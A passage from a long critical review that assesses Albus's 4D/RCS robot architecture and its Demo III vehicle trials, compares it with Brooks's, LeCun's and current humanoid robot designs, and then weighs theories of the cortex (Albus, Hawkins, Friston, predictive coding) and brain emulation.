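Demo III was the Army's main test of 4D/RCS. In *4-D/RCS*, Albus (1997) listed its aims as scouting missions of 2 to 15 kilometres, speeds of up to 33 km/h across country on a dry day and 65 km/h on roads, and up to six vehicles under one supervisor. He acknowledged that no computer program could yet reason through the confusion of a real battlefield, and he expected general image understanding to remain a hard problem well into the 21st century.

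By 2002 engineers had "more or less fully" built planning, world modelling and value judgment for only the three lowest levels, and part of the sensory processing for the lowest two. The vehicles' own plans therefore reached only about 5 seconds ahead, and people did the rest of the planning. In the trials of 2002 and 2003, trained Army scouts drew each route on a map and gave it to the vehicle as a series of satellite-navigation points more than 50 metres apart. *Autonomous Mobility for the Demo III Experimental Unmanned Vehicles* (Lacaze, Murphy and DelGiono, 2002) describes how the controller refined soldiers' commands into detailed paths using a coarse 30-metre map and the vehicle's own sensors.

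The main sensor was a laser scanner that measured distances ten times a second. It could detect the ground up to about 20 metres away and upright objects such as trees up to about 60. At 10 metres per second, the speed Albus used to illustrate the planning horizons, the vehicle would cover 20 metres in 2 seconds, so it would have been planning over ground it could not yet measure. The scanner also registered dust and smoke as solid obstacles. As an interim solution, the vehicle stopped and waited for the dust to clear.

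The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) ranked perception as the Army's first priority for vehicles of this kind. That fits the faults Albus reported, since a planner depends on an accurate map.

### How the vehicles performed

Albus was delighted with the early results and reported that the vehicles regularly crossed more than a kilometre of woods, hills and tall grass without help. At night, he said, they covered difficult ground faster and more reliably than human drivers. But the vehicles sometimes got hopelessly stuck, or had to stop because they were about to do something dangerous.

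The Army Research Laboratory then ran longer trials in the desert, in woods and fields, and in streets cluttered with parked cars and rubbish skips. Some runs were at night, in rain or in falling snow. Albus and Barbera reported that the vehicles covered a total of 550 kilometres and drove without an operator's help for over 90 per cent of both the time and the distance.

*Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, the Pentagon testing office's account for fiscal year 2004, gives a less impressive picture of the same trials. It reports one manual intervention about every 2 kilometres, or every 20 minutes, which works out to an average speed of 6 km/h. By day, the vehicles drove cross-country at a quarter of the speed of manned ones.

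These figures are compatible, and which one matters depends on the use. A vehicle that drives itself over 90 per cent of the time saves its operator a lot of work. But suppose one person supervises six vehicles, as Albus intended, and each needs help 10 per cent of the time. If they get stuck independently of each other, two or more will need help at once about 11 per cent of the time, which could be serious under fire.

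This was still good work by the standards of the time. The Pentagon's account also covers the 2004 Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by the defence research agency DARPA, in which no entrant got further than 8 miles along a 142-mile course. The Army rated the Demo III navigation system at level 6 on its technology readiness scale because it had performed successfully in realistic surroundings. However, nothing in those surroundings moved, as there was no traffic and the only pedestrians were dummies.

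### Adding a level

Albus predicted in 2002 that the vehicles would improve dramatically as engineers added the missing levels. *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Two-Level Planning Technology Assessment* (Bodt, Childers and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2009 experiment that came close to testing this. The researchers set up seven routes on which the planned path led into a dead end, but each had another way to the goal. Operators were not allowed to help.

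The Demo III planner used a map of what the sensors could detect within about 40 metres. When it found no way forward, the vehicle backed up 5 metres, then 10, then 15, looking for a path each time, but it never changed its overall route. Two newer systems sent what the sensors found to a higher-level planner that had a map of the whole area and could choose a different route.

The old planner reached the goal in 33 per cent of its field runs, and the two newer ones in 48 and 64 per cent. This supports the idea that planning at several scales helps, and that information has to travel up the levels as well as down. But the evidence is weak. Bodt and colleagues show paths for only 15 field runs with the old planner, so its 33 per cent probably means five successes. The system that reached 64 per cent also had an extra planner for tight manoeuvres, which may explain part of its lead.

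### What the trials imply about minds

Albus concluded that Demo III had validated the basic principles of the architecture. He extended this conclusion from driving to thinking because, he argued, RCS uses the same machinery at every level and changes only the scale. If so, success at the lower levels is evidence that the higher levels will work too.

The inference is weak because the model's contents change with scale. At the lower levels, the model consists mostly of distances and slopes, which a laser can measure. At the higher levels, it would have to include whether an enemy patrol has noticed the vehicle or whether another driver means to give way. Running the same loop more slowly, on a bigger map, does not provide that knowledge. The trials could not test the inference because human scouts did the work of the upper levels.

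It is also hard to tell how much of the success was due to the architecture, because nobody drove the same courses with the same scanner but a different architecture. Albus and Barbera themselves credited real-time laser imaging with having "broken the perception barrier", and a good sensor would help almost any controller.

RCS relied on engineers to supply its knowledge, and Albus and Barbera's method shows how much work this involved. To program a car to overtake on a two-lane road, they started from driving manuals and expert drivers. They broke the manoeuvre into commands, such as changing to the left lane, and listed several dozen conditions for them. For example, there must be no bridge, tunnel, toll booth or railway crossing ahead, no school bus or post van stopping, and no cyclist. They then worked out what the sensors must detect to check each condition. To avoid overtaking near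 a railway crossing, the car has to recognise the X-shaped warning sign from 600 feet away, which determines the camera resolution it needs.

Listing conditions in this way is sensible when designing a machine for a known job, but Dreyfus said the listing would never end. The several dozen conditions for one manoeuvre are some evidence for his view, although a car does not need a complete list to drive more safely than people.

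Albus and Barbera believed that 4D/RCS answered other philosophical objections, including Searle's complaint that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it. In RCS, the symbol for a tree stays linked to a patch of the camera image, and the system keeps checking its predictions about that patch against new images. This is a more detailed version of the reply about cameras and arms, which Searle had already rejected, but it is a good account of how a symbol can remain connected to an object.

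They also thought that maps and images solve the frame problem. Albus described a fly weaving between the books and papers in his office, presumably without representing the bookcase as a set of logical propositions. A robot can find out what has moved by comparing one image with the next. This works well for position and movement, but it helps less with working out what changes when a firm goes bankrupt, because most of the consequences do not show up in an image.

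Albus and Barbera admitted that a fully developed scientific theory of intelligence did not yet exist, but they thought the understanding of how to build intelligent systems was advancing quickly. This claim is more modest than the one Albus made in 2001, and Demo III supports it much better.

### Brooks's objection to central world models

Rodney Brooks thought it was a mistake to build a robot around a world model. Robots of the early 1980s typically sensed their surroundings, updated a model, made a plan and then acted. The robot could do nothing until every stage worked, and an error in the model corrupted every later stage. At MIT in 1986, Brooks proposed the subsumption architecture, in which each layer connects sensors directly to action. The lowest layer might keep the robot from hitting things, the next might make it wander, and another might make it head for distant places. Each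 layer can override those below it, but if it fails, the lower layers keep working. His student Jonathan Connell used similar methods to build Herbert, which wandered around MIT's offices collecting empty drinks cans without a central model of the building.

Albus and Barbera replied that 4D/RCS does everything subsumption does and more. In every node, a planner looks ahead while a separate process, the executor, reacts immediately to the sensors. The executor follows the latest plan in the buffer without waiting for the next one, and at the lowest level it can act every 5 milliseconds. RCS therefore combines reaction and planning at every level, instead of reacting at the bottom and planning at the top.

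This is a good answer to the complaint that models make robots slow, but it doesn't address Brooks's deeper complaint. He argued that the hard part of intelligence is deciding which features of a messy world matter, and that designers who give a robot categories such as "tree" and "obstacle" have already done that part themselves. The overtaking example supports his argument, because engineers at NIST decided that post vans and toll booths were relevant, and the car only had to detect them.

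The 2009 experiment supports Albus on a different point, the need for memory. A vehicle in a dead end has to remember where it has been and consider places it can't see, and the planner with the least memory did worst. Brooks's company, iRobot, came to a similar view about vacuum cleaners. Its first Roomba, launched in 2002, bounced around a room without a map. In 2015 the company added a map so that the robot could clean several rooms systematically and return to where it had stopped after recharging.

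### The same cycle with learned parts

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture that closely resembles RCS. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a perception module, a world model, a cost module and an actor. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, the cost module scores it, and the actor looks for a sequence with a lower cost. These are Albus's four elements and his planning cycle under different names. LeCun also wanted predictions at several timescales, with less detail in the longer ones, and a faster mode in which the system reacts without planning.

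The main difference is that LeCun wanted the system to learn its world model, largely by watching video, and to learn what to represent as well. His model predicts an abstract summary of the next scene instead of the image itself, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. This responds directly to Brooks's deeper complaint, because training would determine which features matter, instead of an engineer. As in RCS, the designer would still build in the basic costs, which work like drives such as hunger and pain.

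LeCun's group at Meta tested part of the proposal in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained the system on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move an object, it tries many sequences of actions on its model and scores each by how close the predicted scene comes to a picture of the goal. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. In laboratories not included in its training, it picked up and placed objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

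For the longer tasks, people had to give V-JEPA 2 pictures of the intermediate stages, much as Army scouts had supplied the waypoints in Demo III. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, whereas the subsystem level of 4D/RCS was designed to make a new plan every half second. This is partly because V-JEPA 2 uses a large network to predict a whole scene, while Albus's planner used a few simple measurements. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company to develop world models.

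### Fast and slow layers in present robots

Some engineers still divide up the work by hand. *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* (Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian military vehicle with separate modules for perception, for planning its movements and for following the planned path. The vehicle relies on its own sensors and a local map, and doesn't need a route prepared in advance or precise satellite positioning.

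Many humanoid robots now combine a slow learned network with a fast one. In 2025 the company Figure introduced Helix, in which a network of 7 billion connections interprets camera images and spoken instructions 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a list of numbers to a network about ninety times smaller, which moves the arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second. Nvidia's GR00T N1, from the same year, has a similar design. In January 2026 Figure's Helix 02 added a third network underneath, which keeps the whole body balanced and adjusts the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure said this network replaced more than 100,000 lines of handwritten code. These rates come from the developers.

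| System | Slower layer | Faster layer | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4D/RCS, vehicle and subsystem levels | Every 5 seconds | Every 0.5 seconds | 10 |
| GR00T N1 | 10 times a second | 120 times a second | 12 |
| Helix | 7 to 9 times a second | 200 times a second | About 25 |
| Helix 02, lower two layers | 200 times a second | 1,000 times a second | 5 |

The ratios are close enough to Albus's factor of ten to give his theory some support, but they have a partly different cause. A network with billions of connections is too slow to run 200 times a second on the computers a robot can carry, so engineers need a smaller network to act between its updates. If computers were much faster, engineers might merge the layers, although the stability of nested loops would still be a reason to keep them separate.

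These robots also lack much of what Albus considered essential. GR00T N1 and the original Helix go from images and instructions to movements without testing alternative plans on an explicit world model, and they have no separate component for value judgment. In that respect they are closer to Brooks. The messages between layers also differ. An engineer could find out why an RCS vehicle had changed lanes by looking up the command and the conditions that triggered it. In Helix, the message is a list of numbers whose meaning was determined by training, so there is no such record to explain why the robot dropped a cup.

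## Whether there is a theory of the cortex

In 2008 Albus proposed an account of the cerebral cortex, which people need to recognise objects, speak and plan. Other theorists have offered rival accounts. Neuroscience already has one theory good enough to serve as a standard for judging these accounts.

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a nerve fibre carries an impulse. They used measurements from the giant fibre of the squid to work out how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the fibre's membrane at each voltage. From those measurements they calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. An answer of 2 or 200 would have shown that the theory was wrong. Modellers still use the equations to simulate neurons.

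A theory of the cortex should likewise define its quantities well enough to measure them, predict measurements that nobody has made, rule out some results, and specify what to build. Guiding builders is not enough by itself, as RCS shows.

### Albus's cortical unit

Albus built his account around the hypercolumn and the thalamus. A hypercolumn is a patch of cortex about half a millimetre wide. The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that passes signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. The cortex sends signals back to the thalamus, forming a loop.

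Two kinds of neuron carry the traffic. Drivers carry data and keep it in order, so that neighbouring points on the retina stay neighbours in the cortex. Modulators spread their signals widely and change how other cells respond. The traditional view was that modulators simply turn activity up or down. But the modulating fibres that run from the cortex back to the thalamus outnumber the driving fibres that run the other way by at least 20 to 1, and Albus thought that so many fibres must carry something more specific. He put forward four hypotheses:

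1. Modulators carry addresses. They select the places where the brain keeps its estimates, predictions, procedures and pointers. (A pointer is a stored address that links one piece of information to another, as an index entry links a word to a page.)
2. Each hypercolumn works as a single Cortical Computational Unit, together with the parts of the thalamus and other deep structures that serve it.
3. Each unit represents one entity or event.
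4. Each unit consists of a frame, the processes that maintain the frame, and the neurons and synapses that carry out those processes. The frame is like a form with slots for attributes, current state and pointers.

Suppose someone looks at a red mug. Low-level units record the colour and brightness of small patches of the image. A unit one level up groups neighbouring red patches into a surface, and the units set pointers in both directions, from the surface to its patches and from each patch to the surface. Higher up, another unit groups surfaces into an object and matches it to a stored prototype of a mug, which adds the information that it holds liquid. When the eyes move, the mug's image falls on different low-level units, and the brain links those to the same object. Albus thought this could partly explain why the world seems to stand still while its image jumps across the retina.

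This is clear enough to write as a program, but as a theory of the brain it doesn't define its central quantity, because Albus didn't say which pattern of impulses amounts to an address. He wanted a framework that would specify the format of the brain's messages, yet at the end of the same paper he still asked neuroscientists how many units communicate, how often, and "most importantly" what the format and meaning of the messages are. Meanwhile, he suggested adapting the message software from RCS.

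According to Albus, the brain must set or change a pointer between two levels within about 10 milliseconds, and from the bottom level to the top in less than 100. A neuron that fires 50 times a second sends one impulse every 20 milliseconds, so it could not encode an address by itself in 10. Many modulators would have to send the address together as a pattern, and experimenters could check whether such a pattern changes almost as soon as the eyes move. In the *Journal of Mind Theory*, Albus called his framework "both quantitative and experimentally testable". That is fair about the timing, but he did not say what finding would count against the pointers.

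### Whether columns have a function

In *A Computational Model of the Human Visual Cortex*, Albus (2008) wrote that the model "assumes" that the brain's picture of the world resides in arrays of columns. But three years earlier, in *The cortical column*, Horton and Adams (2005) had reviewed half a century of research and reached "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function".

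The idea came from Vernon Mountcastle, who recorded from the cortex of cats in the 1950s. Cells stacked vertically responded to the same kind of touch, but moving sideways, the kind changed abruptly about every half millimetre. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found columns in the visual cortex too, including alternating bands of cells that prefer the left or the right eye. Mountcastle later proposed that the column is a standard module that performs the same computation everywhere in the cortex.

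Haueis and Margulies (2026) argue in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* that seventy years of better methods have not resolved the problems with this proposal. Under a microscope, no visible edge separates one column from the next. Mountcastle tried to solve this with a much narrower "minicolumn", but 90 per cent of the synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres away, well outside it. In the auditory cortex, cells often form an orderly map in some layers and not in others, so no column runs through all six.

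Comparisons between animals are even more awkward. Cats have whiskers but lack barrels, the columns that process whisker signals in mice. Guinea pigs have barrels but don't explore by sweeping their whiskers. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined had no separate bands for the left and right eyes. In others the bands covered only part of the primary visual cortex, and the monkeys' vision was intact. If those bands computed something that sight requires, these animals should have had poorer vision.

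Albus might have replied that function defines his unit, and that cells could do the same work without lining up neatly. This would save the idea of a common computation. But experimenters would then have no way to tell where one unit ends and the next begins, and Albus's third hypothesis, that each unit represents one thing, would be nearly impossible to check. His estimate of a million units would also lose its basis, since he got it from the width of a column.

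Some researchers want to replace the column with a "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of excitatory and inhibitory neuron. Unlike a column, it needs no edges, and its cells need not respond to the same thing. Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether all mammals share such a circuit. Horton and Adams were more pessimistic about finding any common unit, and expected that researchers would have to describe each area's circuits separately. Columns still have defenders, and *Columnar connectome*, from 2019, points to many recordings and brain images in which one stimulus activates a whole column of cells. This evidence shows that columns exist in some areas, which the critics accept, but not that every column does the same job.

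### The thousand brains theory

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who designed the PalmPilot, also started from Mountcastle's proposal but gave the column a much larger role. He argues that each column learns complete models of objects, so the brain has thousands of models of a mug, and he calls this the Thousand Brains Theory. In most other accounts of vision, low-level areas detect edges and higher areas assemble them into objects.

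To model an object, a column has to represent where its sensor is on the object. Hawkins therefore proposed that columns contain something like grid cells. Grid cells are neurons in an older part of the brain that fire at regularly spaced places as a rat crosses a room, which helps the rat track its position. Similar cells in the cortex would track the position of a fingertip on a mug.

Suppose a woman reaches into a bag and touches a smooth curve, which could belong to a mug, a bowl or a vase. She slides her finger 5 centimetres around the object and meets a handle. For each candidate, the column computes where the finger should now be and what it should feel there. Only the mug has a handle there. If she had grasped the object with three fingers, she might not have needed to move. One column might have narrowed the possibilities to a mug or a bowl and another to a mug or a vase, while the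 third ruled out nothing. The columns would then "vote", and the mug would be the only candidate consistent with all three.

The theory predicts grid-like cells throughout the cortex, and neuroscientists had no strong reason to expect them in areas that deal with touch. In 2021 Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported finding grid cells in the touch area of rats. The finding is encouraging, but those cells tracked where the rat was in a room, whereas Hawkins's theory requires cells that track where a paw or whisker is on an object. If thorough searches found no such cells, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

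His group has also turned the theory into software, which they call Monty after Mountcastle. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) presented it as an alternative and a complement to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested it on 77 household objects. Monty moves a small sensor over an object and has to identify the object and its orientation. They reported that it learned quickly and could learn new objects without forgetting old ones, and that voting made recognition faster.

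These are the developers' own results, on rigid objects. Monty also stores ordinary three-dimensional coordinates instead of imitating grid cells, so its success is better evidence for the design than for the account of the brain. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) lists later work on objects made of other objects, a robot hackathon and an ultrasound project. The project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) describes plans for 2026 to build a platform for other developers and add capabilities.

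It's much less clear how the theory extends from objects such as mugs to abstract thought. In the Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked the team how its software would handle this and planning. Hawkins has suggested that people think by moving through a space of ideas as a finger moves over an object. There is some evidence for this in simple cases. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens taught people to navigate a "space" of cartoon birds that varied in the length of their necks and legs, and brain scans showed a signal with the sixfold symmetry of grid cells. But the experimenters had chosen those two dimensions, and someone would still have to explain how the cortex finds dimensions for something like a legal argument, which doesn't come with any.

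### The free energy principle

In April 2005 the Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B (2005) printed a paper by Karl Friston, "A theory of cortical responses", directly before Horton and Adams's review. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed that the cortex infers the causes of its sensations by reducing a quantity he calls free energy:

F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ]

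Here o is an observation, s is one of its possible causes, and q(s) is the probability that the brain currently gives to that cause. According to the brain's model of the world, p(o, s) is the probability that the cause and the observation occur together. The sum runs over all the possible causes.

Suppose a man in bed hears scratching, and a cat and a branch are equally likely to be outside his window. A cat would make this noise with a probability of 0.8 and a branch with a probability of 0.2. The joint probabilities are then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the cat and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the branch. If he keeps an even guess, with q = 0.5 for each,

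F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916

Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, 0.8 for the cat and 0.2 for the branch. With that guess,

F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693

No other guess gives a lower figure. If he is overconfident and puts the probability of the cat at 0.95, F rises again to 0.787. A brain that could calculate F and adjust its guesses to reduce it would therefore arrive at the right probabilities without applying Bayes' rule directly.

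The minimum of 0.693 is −ln 0.5, where 0.5 is the total probability of hearing the noise. Friston calls this minimum the surprise of the observation. The person can't reduce it by guessing better, but can by acting to change what they observe next. He and others have since expanded the idea into the free energy principle, which holds that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were minimising free energy through perception and action.

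An obvious objection is that a creature that avoids surprise should shut itself in a dark room. Friston answers that animals expect to be warm and fed, so a dark room would soon surprise them. This meets the objection, but it turns every desire into a built-in expectation, and the principle doesn't specify which expectations a person has. Anyone using it to design a robot would have to supply them, just as the designer of a controller supplies the reward.

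Critics also complain that no observation could refute the principle. Friston agrees, and compares the principle to that of least action in physics, which yields predictions only after someone specifies a particular system. That position is respectable for a piece of mathematics, but it means that the principle itself rules out nothing about the cortex, and that evidence for a particular model of the brain gives the principle little support. The mathematics is also disputed. In 2022 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues worked through the derivation for some of the simplest systems it should cover. They found that the required conditions held for only a narrow range of these systems, and that one central step is not valid in general.

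### Testing predictive coding

Predictive coding is a process model: it proposes specifically what neurons do, and experiments can refute it. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential version in 1999. In their model, higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back only the errors, meaning the differences between the prediction and the signal. The higher areas then adjust their estimate until the errors balance. Friston's 2005 theory shows how such a circuit could reduce free energy.

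If the noise follows a bell curve, the circuit reaches the same answer as a Kalman filter. In the earlier car example, the prediction was 10 metres (variance 4), the sensor's reading was 12 (variance 1) and the filter's estimate was 11.6. Predictive coding weights each error by dividing it by its variance. At 11.6, the sensor's weighted error is 0.4/1 = 0.4 and the prediction's is 1.6/4 = 0.4. These are equal and push the estimate in opposite directions, so it stays at 11.6.

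Rao and Ballard used the model to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond to a short line but much less to a longer one. In photographs, lines usually continue, so the higher level predicts the rest of a long line and little error remains. But researchers had known about these cells for decades, and simple inhibition between neighbouring cells could also explain their responses.

Georg Keller and colleagues (2012) did a better test. Mice ran on a ball while the scenery on a screen moved in step with them. When the scenery occasionally froze, some cells in the primary visual cortex fired strongly. They fired less if the scenery stopped while the mouse was only watching. A cell that reported only the image would respond the same way whether or not the mouse was running. In 2025 Magdalena Solyga and Keller reported similar responses in the auditory cortex when a sound that depended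 on running speed stopped unexpectedly. The responses grew if the scenery froze at the same moment. These results support the existence of error signals, but they don't fit a strict hierarchy in which each sense deals with its own errors before passing them up.

Other experiments count against the model more directly. Shohei Furutachi and colleagues (2024) taught mice to expect a particular picture at one point in a virtual corridor, then showed them a different one. Under predictive coding, cells should signal the difference between the two pictures. Instead, cells tuned to the new picture responded more strongly to it, so surprise seemed to amplify the signal without subtracting the prediction.

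In a 2024 preprint, Jacob Westerberg and colleagues reported an experiment in which mice and monkeys learned to expect the last of four images to differ from the other three. Early visual areas still responded strongly to the expected change. When the fourth image unexpectedly matched the others, the early areas barely reacted, though some higher areas did. The simplest explanation is that cells tire when an image is repeated and fresh cells respond to a new one, which requires no prediction. Kaitlyn Gabhart, Yihan Xiong and André Bastos concluded in a 2025 review that genuine prediction errors seem to arise in the prefrontal cortex, at the top of the hierarchy, and not in the sensory areas. Bastos had himself helped Friston design the standard circuit for predictive coding in 2012.

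The conflict may come partly from differences between the tasks. Keller's mice caused the motion they saw, while Westerberg's animals watched a screen, and the brain may handle these situations differently. In 2025 a large group of researchers published a plan to use the Allen Institute's OpenScope programme to present several kinds of surprise under the same conditions and find out whether one mechanism handles them all.

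Takuya Isomura and colleagues (2023) tested the free energy mathematics on rat neurons in a dish. They mixed two hidden signals and delivered the mixture through 32 electrodes. Over many sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. A model that reduced free energy, fitted to early recordings, predicted how the responses would later change. A theory should make quantitative predictions like this one, although separating two signals is much simpler than what a whole cortex does.

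Predictive coding does better than Albus's unit on the four tests. It defines predictions and errors, it has led to new experiments, and it rules out results that some experimenters have since reported. The version in which sensory areas pass up subtracted errors is probably wrong, or at least far from general. The claim that the cortex uses predictions in some way looks much safer, but it is also much vaguer.

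### Machines that use active inference

Active inference applies the same mathematics to action. The agent scores each action by how likely it is to bring about the outcomes the agent prefers, and by how much information the agent expects it to provide. Suppose a rat knows that food is in the left or right arm of a maze, with equal probability, and that a sign at the entrance shows which. Reading the sign brings no food, but it removes ln 2 = 0.693 units of uncertainty, so the rat reads the sign first, whereas an agent that valued only immediate food would guess.

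In 2025 the company Verses, where Friston is chief scientist, described AXIOM, a program that learns simple video games. It had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games, and it did better than two deep-learning programs in most of them, with a smaller model and no backpropagation. However, the developers designed the games themselves and built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and occasionally affect one another, which suits bouncing balls very well. Another team at the company used active inference to control a simulated household robot that moves objects from room to room, and reported beating earlier systems on a standard test.

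These programs show that active inference can guide engineering, but an engineer can use the equations without believing that they describe every living thing. Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley more or less did this when they helped build AXIOM after helping write the 2022 critique of the principle.

### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether more data alone could decide between the rival accounts, using a device whose workings nobody disputes. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor nearly identical to the one in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope, traced its connections and written a simulation that shows the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and three games, Donkey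 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours.

A student of computing would explain that the chip repeats a cycle. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with circuits such as adders, and stores the result in small memories called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods would lead to that explanation.

| Method | What it found | What is true of the chip |
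| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that hold a stored value | There is one physical type, and the groups reflect the circuits around it |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | They do simple jobs such as addition, and none is for a particular game |
| Comparing activity with the picture | Some transistors that track the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | None of the five examples is directly related to that brightness |
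| Averaging the activity of a region | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products |
| Testing whether one region's activity predicts another's | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it doesn't influence them | The influence runs both ways |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Correct, but they don't reveal how the chip computes |

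The experiment with disabled transistors shows the problem best. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, disabling any one of another 200 stopped two, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. (With the 186 in the table, these counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that they had found a Donkey Kong transistor. In *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Science News that the core problem of his field was that researchers can assign functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

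The obvious objection is that brains differ from chips. Jonas and Kording accept that neurons are noisier, slower, more varied and far more richly connected than transistors, and that evolution doesn't work like a design team. They answer that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. One difference may make the brain easier to understand, though. Losing one neuron rarely matters, so neuroscientists usually study damage to whole regions, which can show roughly where a function is. Jonas and Kording grant that disabling the console's entire graphics chip would also show roughly where a function is, but they don't count knowing its location as understanding.

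Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* also questions whether the brain has a hierarchy of parts like the chip's, which runs from transistors to adders to the whole processor because people designed it that way. Nobody knows whether the brain has one, so the methods may have failed to find a kind of structure in the chip that brains don't have. If so, that is worse for Albus, because his cortical units are supposed to be parts of this kind.

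A third reply is that Jonas and Kording should have studied the chip's behaviour before its circuits. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses their result to question whether anyone can infer what governs behaviour by examining the processor. In their study the chip only started up each game, and nobody played. A researcher who had first studied the games would have noticed that they keep score, and would have known to look for a circuit that adds. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say the most obvious help would have come from better theories, because they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. This supports making bold proposals like those of Albus, Hawkins and Friston, even if each turns out to be wrong, but only if the brain is simple enough for somebody to guess how it works. Jonas and Kording warn that if it isn't, guessing and testing may never converge.

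Engineers may be far from duplicating the brain in electronics, as Communications of the ACM concluded from the study, but the experiment doesn't show this. Jonas and Kording had a duplicate of the chip, and it ran the games. Its makers needed only the wiring and the rule that each transistor follows, and the simulation would have worked even if nobody knew what an adder was. Someone who knew a brain's wiring and the rule that each neuron follows, which is the function H_k that Albus left unspecified, might likewise copy the brain without a theory of the cortex.

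## Brain maps and brain simulations

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy a brain by recording its wiring and the behaviour of its parts, then simulating both on a computer, as enthusiasts did with the 6502 chip. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a plan for it in 2008, the year Albus proposed his cortical units. An emulation models individual neurons instead of Albus's units, so it needs much more data but much less understanding of how the brain works.

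*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. It contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but, if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Most researchers use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of a nervous system.

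### From brain tissue to a running model

The usual route has five steps:

1. Researchers preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope.
2. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section. People then correct the places where it has split one neuron in two or joined two together.
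3. Software finds the synapses and counts how many each neuron makes onto every other. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them.
4. Modellers estimate whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, and how each neuron responds to its inputs.
5. They run the model and compare its activity or behaviour with that of living animals.

The map is of limited help in step 4, the attempt to fill in Albus's function H_k. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) lists some of what the synapse counts leave out, including the current each synapse passes, the delay before it acts and the electrical properties of each neuron. Many modellers therefore assume a very simple neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. It adds up its inputs, its voltage leaks away over time, and it fires if the voltage reaches a threshold.

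Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage has risen by 7 millivolts, and each synapse adds 0.3. A signal through 30 synapses adds 9 millivolts, so the neuron fires. A signal through 10 synapses adds only 3, so the neuron doesn't fire unless other signals arrive before the voltage leaks away. But if those 10 synapses are three times as strong as the modeller assumed, the simulated neuron should have fired, and the error will spread to every neuron it connects to.

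Neurons also send signals outside synapses by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to other cells and change how they respond. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm *C. elegans* while recording from others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses.

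### Forty years with the worm's wiring

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections. They took 15 years and had to combine images from several worms. About ten maps of individual worms now exist, and they show that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Either many connections matter little, or copying a particular worm requires a map of that worm.

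Nobody has yet emulated the worm. Volunteers and scientists began the OpenWorm project in 2011, and its simulated worm can crawl but lacks much of the real animal's behaviour, such as learning. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, adds feedback from the body and surroundings. It includes 136 of the neurons, and its builders adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the neurons' activity roughly matched those in recordings. These correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, were typically off by about 0.28. Because the builders fitted the model to them, the match is not a prediction. The model also reproduced one of the worm's many behaviours, the zigzag path it takes towards an attractive chemical.

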